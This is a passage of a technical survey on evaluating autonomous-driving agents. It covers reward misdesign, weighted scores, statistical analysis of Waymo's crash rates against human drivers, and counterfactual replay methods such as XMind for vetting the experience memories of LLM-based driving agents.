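In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the same role as a combined score, and a badly chosen one can encourage dangerous driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight sanity checks for such rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied the checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them, including a tolerance for crashes far beyond that of human drivers.

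One of the checks compares three outcomes: the car completes its drive, crashes on the way, or stays parked. If the reward ranks them in that order of success, parking, crash, there is a crash probability at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. With values $U$ for the three outcomes, it is

$$r^*=\frac{U_{\text{success}}-U_{\text{parked}}}{U_{\text{success}}-U_{\text{crash}}}$$

A driver that maximises the reward would drive rather than park at any risk below $r^*$. Knox and colleagues converted $r^*$ into a distance between crashes to compare it with human accident records.

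In the self-play study, for example, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore that later rewards count for less, $r^*$ is (1 − 0) / (1 + 1), or 50%. If a scene covers 90 metres, the reward would favour driving over parking even with a crash every 180 metres on average. The same calculation works for the benchmark scores if a crash means an at-fault collision with a vehicle.

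| Reward or score | Parked | Success | Crash | Crash risk at which driving stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| NAVSIM, first version | 58 | 100 | 0 | 42% |
| nuPlan | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| CARLA 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 59 | none, since even a certain crash beats parking |

These percentages describe how much crash risk the formula allows, not how often the driver crashes. The self-play driver without human data caused a collision in only 2.1% of its scenes, because it could usually reach the goal without one. The allowed risk matters when safety and progress conflict. Under NAVSIM, a safe and comfortable drive with 80% progress scores 92. A faster drive with full progress has a higher expected score as long as its risk of crashing within four seconds stays below 8%.

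A larger crash penalty would solve this in theory. If a successful drive earns 1 and parking earns 0, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 to limit acceptable crashes to one in 100,000 drives. But with a penalty that large, an untrained driver would probably learn to stay parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty small for this reason. A reward that works for training may therefore be a poor standard for judging the trained driver. Developers can use one formula for training and a stricter one for testing or for accepting memories.

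Rewards can also have unintended side effects. In the self-play study, each step of delay reduced the value of reaching the goal by 1%. At the average durations, the fast version's arrival was worth about 30% more than the slower version's. Cornelisse and colleagues describe this as an undesirable pressure to finish as quickly as possible, whereas a human driver only wants to arrive on time. An earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine separately tuned reward terms to produce natural driving.

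### The weights are value judgements

Every formula sets how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. Under CARLA's current coefficients, running four stop signs lowers the score as much as hitting a pedestrian, and running three red lights lowers it more. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route also scores higher than one that drives perfectly but stops after 49% of it. The organisers surely don't believe these drives are equally bad morally, but they had to choose coefficients, and any choice would produce comparisons like these.

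Asking people for the right numbers helps only to a point. While developing new measures for CARLA, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States had people score simulated drives, and their scores varied widely. The laboratory's explanation was that people recognise bad driving when they see it, but have no training in measuring it or in ranking weaving against speeding or driving in the wrong lane. The Reasonable Crowd avoided part of this problem by asking only which of two drives was better.

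If one drive is at least as good as another on every term and better on one, it never scores lower, whatever positive weights the formula uses. A fixed formula is also useful for checking whether a new version of a driver has become worse. But most of the interesting comparisons involve a trade-off, and their results can depend on the weights. In the first version of NAVSIM, raising the weight of progress from 5 to 8 would put the brisk car with the near miss ahead of the parked one. Experiments can show how often near misses lead to injuries, but they can't show which weight is correct, because someone has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid those injuries. Setting the safe-and-swift score's limit at 90% of a reference speed involves the same kind of decision.

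Random variation can affect a combined score as much as the weights do. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that identical drivers scored more than a point apart on the CARLA leaderboard, where the best score in its comparison was 6.9. The paper's own two entries scored 5.2 and 5.6, so they are too close to rank.

Averaging is particularly risky when choosing which drives to store in an experience memory. If a developer stored every drive with a nuPlan score above 50, the brisk car's decisions would be included, because full marks for progress and keeping to the speed limit make up for the near miss. The agent would later retrieve the decision to close in on the car ahead without the score that recorded the problem. A developer can prevent this by requiring a drive to pass each term separately. The parked car would then be excluded for its lack of progress, the brisk car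 for its time to collision and the smooth car for its collision.

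## Comparing accident rates over many miles

A combined score has to weight near misses because nobody knows exactly how much harm they lead to. An accident rate avoids this problem by counting the harm itself. Crashes injure and kill people, so a driver with fewer of them per mile is safer in the sense that matters most.

Counting crashes also requires no theory of good driving. The total includes crashes from dangers that no rule-writer thought of. It also includes crashes for which a fault rule wouldn't blame the car, such as when it stops for no reason and another car hits it from behind. Staying parked can't improve a car's crash rate, because it adds no miles.

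Over enough miles, accident rates can distinguish a safe driver from a lucky one. Suppose one driver averages 4 crashes per million miles and another averages 1.3. Over 100,000 miles, the first has a 67% chance of having no crashes and the second has an 88% chance, so a clean record is weak evidence of which driver is safer. Over 10 million miles, the first will usually have between 28 and 53 crashes and the second between 6 and 21. Jonathan Adkins, head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge autonomous vehicles by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video.

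Crash counts mean little without the distance driven. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

### How many miles it takes

If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the number in $n$ miles follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events:

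$$P(k\text{ crashes})=\frac{(\lambda n)^k e^{-\lambda n}}{k!}$$

The chance of no crash at all is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or more at 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive so far without a crash that this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of trials.

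In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied a nearly identical formula to deaths. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

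The same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are much more common than deaths. These are minimum distances. The 275 million miles would rise to 435 million with one death and to 964 million with five.

Measuring the rate precisely takes far longer than ruling out a high one. After $x$ events, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of a hundred cars. A fleet with half the death rate would have to drive twice as far to reach 96 deaths.

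Fleets have grown faster than that example assumed. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and its safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years.

Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers cannot prove safety this way before releasing their cars, still holds. Waymo collected most of these miles by running a taxi service on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that accurate measurement might be impossible until many such vehicles were already on the road.

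### The insurance institute's study

The most useful outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The Waymo cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

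The comparison group was everyone who drove in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the same years, and they drove about 222 billion miles. Teoh and colleagues took data on human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports. They left out freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not use freeways at the time. They could not match the human driving to Waymo's by time of day or type of vehicle.

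The hardest part was deciding what counts as a crash. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while more than half of human drivers' crashes were never reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that some drivers don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and counted an incident if an airbag deployed or if they judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car.

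The study's result depends most on which crashes the researchers judged to be reportable. Of the 372 crashes by driverless Waymo cars in the sample, they rated 25 as reportable, 39 as possibly reportable and 308 as too minor. They counted the first two groups. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 would have put it 83% above. The second comparison would be unfair because it would include every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

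The team also checked whether the companies' reports mentioned police involvement. Across all companies, the reports mentioned it for 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the minor ones. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that, if anything, they counted too many crashes. The totals suggest a slight undercount instead, since these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes and the team counted 159. But the difference is not alarming, because police may attend a scrape involving a robotaxi that they would ignore between two ordinary cars.

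### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | about 4% higher |

The Austin result is almost meaningless. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any true rate from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

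Waymo's crash rate was not much higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the human rate in San Francisco was only about half the human rate in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human crashes in the police data involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco never entered the database. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for police reports, $300 compared with $1,000 in California. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and about 81% lower in Phoenix, though the San Francisco figure comes from only five crashes.

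The areas also don't match well. Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco, while the human data include Oakland and other surrounding places. If the denser city streets are riskier, the study underestimates Waymo's advantage there.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports larger reductions than 68%, mainly because it concentrates on more serious crashes.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
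|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| IIHS, with injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

For injury crashes, the two sources give almost the same percentage, but Waymo's rates for its own cars and for human drivers are both more than twice as high as those from IIHS. For its own cars, Waymo counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues left out cases such as a person who complained of pain and then walked away. For human drivers, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, both of which raise the rate.

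Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Weighting by location makes a large difference in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 and IIHS puts it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that fivefold gap. Weighting by location is reasonable in principle, since a taxi in the city centre should be compared with other drivers there, but the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on it. Even against the uncorrected human rate from IIHS, which is a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is 55% lower.

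The 95% figure for serious injuries is based on very few cases. Waymo's numbers imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three is so sensitive to chance that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so a few missing reports could double the count.

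### What can distort the rate

People often confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crashes are counted per vehicle, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. Both IIHS and Waymo avoid this error.

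Waymo and human drivers may use different roads even within a city. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit, so it is unclear whether Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, 41% compared with 27% for humans. If it does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison makes it look worse than it should. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and none of the cities gets much snow.

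The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate baseline because it reflects how people drive, but beating it does not show that a car meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The company can partly rule out the possibility that its cars do well because they are new. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

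In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so nobody inside could be injured. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the 82% reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats don't explain most of Waymo's lower injury rate.

Another problem is that empty trips add traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If each passenger mile requires an empty one, replacing a private car trip doubles the distance driven. Waymo's injury crashes per passenger mile would then be 64% below the human rate instead of 82%. The correction would be smaller for trips that replace human taxis, which also drive empty miles.

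Remote staff also contribute to the safety record, but the crash data don't show how often their help prevented a crash. This hardly matters to a city deciding whether to allow the service, because the staff are part of the service. It matters more when judging the driving software alone, or when forecasting how safe the service will be with fewer staff per car.

The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that any software update or change in where and how the cars operate could invalidate the earlier record. Waymo combines the miles from all software versions because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for each one. It relies on separate tests before each release to decide whether the new software is safe.

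The crash rate could not replace those tests because an update that made the cars more dangerous could go unnoticed for more than a week. Waymo drives almost 4 million miles a week and would expect about 2.6 injury crashes in that distance. Suppose an update doubled the risk, and the company raised an alarm at six or more injury crashes in a week. With the old software, that many would happen by chance in about 5% of weeks. With the update, the company would notice the change in the first week only about 40% of the time.

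Even in the IIHS study, both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo. Federal law requires the reports, and hiding a serious crash would be difficult, but no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues therefore could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox. Their 68% figure covers only Waymo's cars in four cities, up to the end of 2024.

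### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes by driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average and a 33% chance of having none, so their record does not show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

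The human rate of 2.2 is twice the one that Kalra and Paddock used, mostly because a crash between two cars counts twice. Against this baseline, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would show an improvement. Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but its safety page includes deaths only in a joint category with serious injuries, on the grounds that it has too few miles for a separate result. Whether it has too few depends on how many fatal crashes its cars have had. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. One or none for Waymo would be a significant improvement, while two would fall just short.

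### Harm without a collision

Even an accurate crash rate omits some of the harm a robotaxi can do. The school-bus violations and the blocked ambulances didn't count toward it. To match police data, which don't include untouched vehicles, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when the car swerves and makes two others collide.

Passengers can come to harm too, and Yarin and Anand (2026) describe several cases in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the company called the emergency services almost a hundred times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out of the car. Elsewhere, a robotaxi kept driving while teenagers hung out of its windows. A robotaxi usually responds to trouble by stopping and contacting support, which can leave a passenger stuck in a flooded street or near someone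 threatening. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, add that streets lose some informal protection when there are no drivers to notice a crime or help a stranger.

These examples show that the harms exist, but not how common they are. Almost a hundred emergency calls could be many or few, depending on the number of rides and on how often human taxi drivers make such calls. Removing the driver also removes a danger, and Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many passengers, especially women, feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. A fair comparison would need a rate for each of these harms, and Yarin and Anand argue that the industry first has to agree on how to define and count the harms.

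### Why a good rate cannot approve a single choice

A low crash rate is good evidence about a fleet's safety, but it does not show that any particular decision was sound. If a car makes one decision per second and averages 25 miles per hour, it makes 144 million decisions in a million miles. At Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study, it would crash once every 112 million decisions.

Such a record can contain many bad decisions. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is bad, and each bad decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash, about 1,100 times the risk of the average decision. Over 50 million miles, the fleet would make 720,000 bad decisions, which would cause about seven crashes. A total of 64 crashes with them would be too close to 57 without them to tell apart, because chance alone could move a count of 64 anywhere between 49 and 82.

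A developer also cannot apply this method to one stored choice at a time. To show with 95% confidence that a choice is no riskier than the average decision in Waymo's fleet, they would have to repeat it about 340 million times without a crash. A fleet accumulates that many decisions only by combining all kinds of situations, so its record applies to the mixture as a whole. But an agent with an experience memory may retrieve one pair from that mixture and use it repeatedly.

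A crash rate is better suited to testing a whole memory. But if the rate rises after a developer adds a thousand pairs, it doesn't show which pairs caused the increase.

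## Testing a choice before accepting it

On a real road, a driver makes each choice once and never finds out how the alternatives would have turned out. A simulator can return to the same moment, with every vehicle back in its place, and try another action. Researchers can use this *counterfactual test* to judge a single decision, which they can't do from a session without accidents or a fleet's crash rate.

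### Reviewing near misses as well as crashes

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended DiLu's review of crashes to near misses, but without replaying anything. Its agent describes traffic as a grid of five rows and three columns, with the ego vehicle in the middle. Each cell holds a risk level from 0 to 3. For most neighbouring vehicles, the level depends on how much their danger zones overlap with the ego vehicle's. For vehicles directly ahead or behind, it depends on distance and time to collision. Two scenes match exactly if all 15 numbers are the same, a stricter test than DiLu's comparison of texts.

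A collision or safety violation triggers a review, and the paper's diagram also includes near misses. If the ego vehicle crashed while changing lanes, the program marks that side as unsafe for the risk pattern and adds a mirror image for the other side. For other crashes, GPT-4o examines the moments before and after and proposes a better action, which the agent stores with a confidence of 1. If a later dangerous scene exactly matches the stored one, the agent carries out the stored action without querying a language model.

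GPT-4o's suggestion can therefore become an automatic response without being tested. Mirroring also makes an unlucky crash distort the memory more. If another driver swerves into the ego vehicle during a sound lane change to the left, the memory gains two warnings against changing lanes.

RESPOND finished 100%, 80% and 70% of its sessions on three roads of increasing difficulty. The paper compares this with 70%, 65% and 35% for DiLu, but those figures match DiLu's original results with GPT-3.5, while RESPOND used GPT-4o-mini. The fairer baseline is RESPOND's own agent without memory, which finished 70%, 55% and 35%. RESPOND still beats it by 25 to 35 percentage points.

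Chen and colleagues also report that RESPOND learned from 6 collisions, compared with about 40 for DiLu. The 40 appears to be the number of pairs in DiLu's memory, which also stores successes. How much the near misses contributed is unclear, because the paper gives no threshold for them and counts only collisions in its learning results.

### Was the crash avoidable?

Before correcting a decision that preceded a crash, a developer should check whether another decision would have helped. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes a direct test, which reruns the last moments before the crash with a modified driver. If the crash happens at step $n$, the car's reaction time is $\rho$ and each step lasts $\Delta t$, the rerun starts at step

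$$n-\left\lceil \rho/\Delta t\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and one step per second, it starts two steps before the crash. Starting much earlier could produce an entirely different drive.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a cheaper test without a rerun. They count a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance:

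$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2\times 6.5}+1.5$$

At 25 metres per second, this is about 50 metres. The formula does not allow for reaction time, and free space to the side may disappear a moment later, so Ghazal and colleagues treat the result as weak evidence. In their CARLA tests, about 40% of collisions were avoidable in one setup and 80% in another with a different speed policy. In the first setup, a reviewer who looked only at the last two seconds would have found nothing to correct in about 60% of the crashes, although an earlier decision may have been at fault.

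### How XMind tests the alternatives

Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *XMind*, combine the search for an avoidable moment with a test of every available action. Their agent runs on GPT-6 Astra and drives in Highway-env with the usual five actions. The program saves the state of the simulator before recent decisions and at the riskiest moment of the session. Once the session is over, it works as follows:

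1. If there was no accident, it selects the decision at which a nearby vehicle posed the greatest risk. It skips the session if that risk was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If there was a crash, it works backwards through the saved decisions and selects the last one at which some action could still have avoided the crash.
3. It restarts the simulator from that decision once for each available action, under four traffic conditions. One leaves the traffic unchanged, and the others alter the motion of the surrounding vehicles.
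4. After one second, a follow-up policy takes over for three more. One policy simply follows the car ahead, and the other always picks the least risky action. Five actions, four traffic conditions and two policies make 40 replays.

For each action $a$, XMind calculates the share of traffic conditions in which both follow-up policies crash:

$$q(a)=1-\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{Rec}(a,n)$$

$\text{Rec}(a,n)$ is 1 if at least one policy avoids a collision in condition $n$, and 0 otherwise. An action is *recoverable* if $q=0$ and *dangerous* if $q\ge 0.5$. If $q$ is in between, the action is *uncertain*, meaning it failed in exactly one of the four conditions.

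Among the recoverable actions, XMind prefers the one with the highest value of

$$p(a)-0.5\,r(a)$$

Here $p$ is the distance covered, relative to a reference speed, and $r$ is the highest risk during the replay. Both are averages over the four conditions, and $r$ uses the safer of the surviving policies. The next table applies the formulas to invented numbers for a car approaching a slower one.

| Action | Conditions in which both policies crash | $q$ | Label | $p$ | $r$ | $p-0.5r$ |
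|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0 of 4 | 0 | recoverable | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Change lane to the left | 0 of 4 | 0 | recoverable | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Change lane to the right | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | uncertain | – | – | – |
| Keep speed | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | dangerous | – | – | – |
| Speed up | 4 of 4 | 1 | dangerous | – | – | – |

XMind prefers the lane change to the left, although slowing down is less risky, because the lane change makes more progress.

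XMind stores a moment only if some available actions were recoverable and others dangerous, so that the choice mattered. The example meets this condition. If the agent had kept its speed and been lucky, DiLu could have stored that decision as a success, while XMind would label it dangerous and recommend the lane change. XMind would not store needless braking on an empty road, because no action there is dangerous. It also wouldn't correct the braking, because it examines only one moment per session.

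When driving, the agent first chooses an action without using the stored moments. If the recommended action in a matching moment is different, the model receives the evidence and decides again. In one published example, the agent first chose to slow down behind another vehicle. In the stored moment, changing lanes to the right had avoided a crash under all four traffic conditions, while the other four actions had always ended in one. The agent then changed lanes to the right.

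### What XMind's results support

Guo and colleagues compared XMind with three earlier systems, all running on GPT-6 Astra. The last two columns show results for the densest traffic, and the average minimum TTC covers only sessions without a crash.

| System | Success, four lanes | Success, five lanes | Success, five lanes, densest traffic | Average speed (m/s) | Average minimum TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
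| DiLu | 70.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% | 13.3 | 4.63 |
| KoMA (one car) | 73.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 14.9 | 4.43 |
| RESPOND | 86.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 10.6 | 5.70 |
| XMind | 93.3% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 4.44 |

Even with a far stronger language model, DiLu crashed in more than half of its sessions in the densest traffic. Its success rates on the five-lane roads were only 8 and 12 percentage points higher than in the original paper. This may reflect the limits of its memory or the way Guo and colleagues rebuilt it. Jia and Li found that DiLu succeeded in 37.5% of merges with a subtly faulty version of its memory and 67% with the version they had checked. The RESPOND rerun is probably more faithful, since Heye Huang is an author of both papers.

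XMind's lead over DiLu is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from caution, because XMind drove more than 2 metres per second slower on every road. Its lead over RESPOND is only about 7 points, which could be chance. The paper also describes only one memory per system, although Jia and Li showed how much results can vary between memories built the same way.

The main evidence that the replays help is a comparison with a version without them, in which the language model chose the preferred action by reflecting on the session. Without replays, success in the densest traffic fell from 83.3% to 78.9%. Guo and colleagues describe 90 sessions per setting, so the difference is 75 successes against 71. The 95% interval for the benefit of the replays runs from −7 to +16 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would require about 1,200 sessions per version.

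The evidence may be even weaker, because every other success rate in the tables for these roads is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the other versions drove only 30 sessions each. If so, the comparison is 25 out of 30 against 71 out of 90, and the interval runs from −11 to +20 points, which is consistent with either a useful improvement or none. There is better evidence that stored experience as a whole helps, since the agent reached only 66.7% when it saw just the last few seconds of traffic.

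XMind also crashed less often than RESPOND in the densest traffic, but in the sessions each system finished, XMind's minimum time to collision (TTC) averaged 4.44 seconds, compared with 5.70 for RESPOND. This could be partly because XMind survived some difficult sessions in which RESPOND crashed, and these count only towards XMind's average. That can't explain the whole gap if XMind also finished every session that RESPOND did. Even if the extra sessions had a minimum TTC of zero, XMind's average for the others would be 4.83 seconds, still well below RESPOND's. An average of 4.44 seconds is not alarming in itself, but the comparison shows that a system can crash less often and still keep smaller margins.

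### What the replays miss

XMind's labels still depend on whether the car crashes, but within four seconds instead of 30. XMind labels an action recoverable even if it misses another vehicle by only a few centimetres in every replay, and an illegal action can also be recoverable. Risk affects only how XMind ranks the recoverable actions, and progress can outweigh it.

One successful follow-up policy is also enough for an action to count as safe. Suppose that a lane change always ends in a crash if the car then follows the vehicle ahead, but never if it picks the least risky action. Half of the replays end in a crash, yet $q$ is zero. The label shows that recovery was possible, but not that this agent would have managed it. A developer could add the agent itself as a follow-up policy, although this would require many more calls to the language model. Both policies may also miss a way to avoid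 a crash, so some actions labelled dangerous may be safe.

The result also depends on how the other vehicles react. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tests the same drivers in two kinds of traffic on nuPlan's recorded scenes. In the simple traffic, a formula adjusts the other vehicles' speed but never steers them around anything. In the learned traffic, a neural network trained on real driving controls them. The recorded human path scored 75.9 in the simple traffic and 94.3 in the learned traffic. A learned planner scored 83.2 and 88.5, so changing the traffic reversed their order. XMind's four conditions vary how the other vehicles move but use the same model of how they respond, so an error in that model could affect all four.

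Guo and colleagues also tested XMind on 231 dangerous events from real roads. Compared with the human drivers' choices, its choices lowered average peak risk by 3.6%, 9.1% and 1.8% on three sets of recordings. Without stored moments, the reductions were 1.7%, 7.4% and 2.0%, so the memory helped slightly on two of the three sets. The team judged these choices with the same kind of replay that had built the memory, so the test could not reveal errors in the replay method.

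### "What if" questions about recorded drives

Developers can't rerun a real drive from a saved state, as they can with a simulation, so some use *driving world models*, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see after a given action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers usually get an answer from these models to a different question from the one they asked.

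Let $H$ be the recording up to the decision, $F^+$ the recording of what happened next, $a'$ the alternative action and $Y$ the resulting video. The developer wants the probability on the left, but the model provides the one on the right:

$$p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^+)\quad\text{instead of}\quad p(Y\mid H,a')$$

In their example, a red car emerges from a side street shortly after the decision. The developer asks what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The model's input video ends at the decision, before the red car appears, so the model generates a plausible future without it. An action that would have caused a crash could then look safe.

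Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with the other action and record the true result. Neither of the two world models they tested matched the true result. The results improved substantially when they transferred what the camera had recorded after the decision into the new view and let the model fill in the rest. Their test covers only about a second, which is too short to judge most merges, and other road users don't react to the change during that time.

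XMind avoids this problem by restoring the saved state. Replaying it with unchanged traffic shows what would have happened in that session, at least in the simulator. Replaying it with altered traffic shows whether the action would also work in similar situations. An acceptance rule needs the first result to find the mistake and the second to decide whether the correction is a good example.

### Storing the conditions with the correction

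A correction can pass its test and still be wrong in a situation that only looks similar. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, address this in agents that write proofs, program code and database queries. When an action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes and tests each from a copy of the original state. It considers a change for storage only if it raises the result by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

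$$\Delta(a')=U(H(s,a'))-U(H(s,a))$$

Here $H$ is the program that checks the result of an action in state $s$, and $U$ turns that result into a score. The record contains both actions, their test results and the conditions under which the correction applies. For example, if a query for people aged at least 18 leaves out those who are exactly 18, the correction should apply only to requests that include the boundary, not to a request for people over 18.

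Pu and colleagues tested the conditions on tasks that resembled earlier ones but for which the old correction was wrong. Memory made the result worse in 11.8% of cases with the conditions and 34.2% without them. Untested corrections raised one agent's average score by 5.2 points, while the full system, which tests corrections, raised it by 18.5.

These results support testing more strongly than XMind's 4.4-point gap does, but testing is easier here because a proof checker gives a definite answer, while a driving simulator can only estimate what other drivers would do. The system also tests alternatives only after a failure, so it would not examine a dangerous lane change that ended well.

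A driving example shows that the strictness of matching also matters. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stores situations in which its planner got a low combined score, together with the path a human driver took. The planner scored 91.0 on NAVSIM without this memory. With it, the planner scored 91.7 when stored cases needed a similarity of at least 0.90, but 90.4 at 0.70 and 89.4 at 0.99. The 0.70 threshold probably let in misleading cases. The result at 0.99 is harder to explain, because a planner that hardly ever uses its memory should score near 91.0.

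### Deleting pairs that don't help

Some bad pairs will pass any test, but their effect on later decisions can reveal them. Xiong and colleagues, whose experiments on adding memories showed the value of a reliable check, also tested rules for deleting them. For the path planner AgentDriver, they deleted a stored pair $i$ if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the resulting paths were, on average, more than 5 metres from the human driver's:

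$$n_i\ge 5\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} e_{i,k}>5\text{ m}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of uses and $e_{i,k}$ is the error on the $k$-th use.

With the strict check, deletion reduced AgentDriver's memory from 1,178 pairs to 846 and raised its success rate from 50.9% to 51.8%. The gain was only about 17 successes in 2,000 cases, but the other two agents improved by around 4 percentage points. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered AgentDriver's success rate from 37.0% to 34.0%. An unreliable judge can apparently do harm both by admitting bad pairs and by deleting good ones.

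Deleting pairs that the agent rarely retrieved reduced the memory further, to 467 pairs, and left the success rate with the strict check at 50.9%. This saves space, but it wouldn't remove a bad example that the agent retrieves often.

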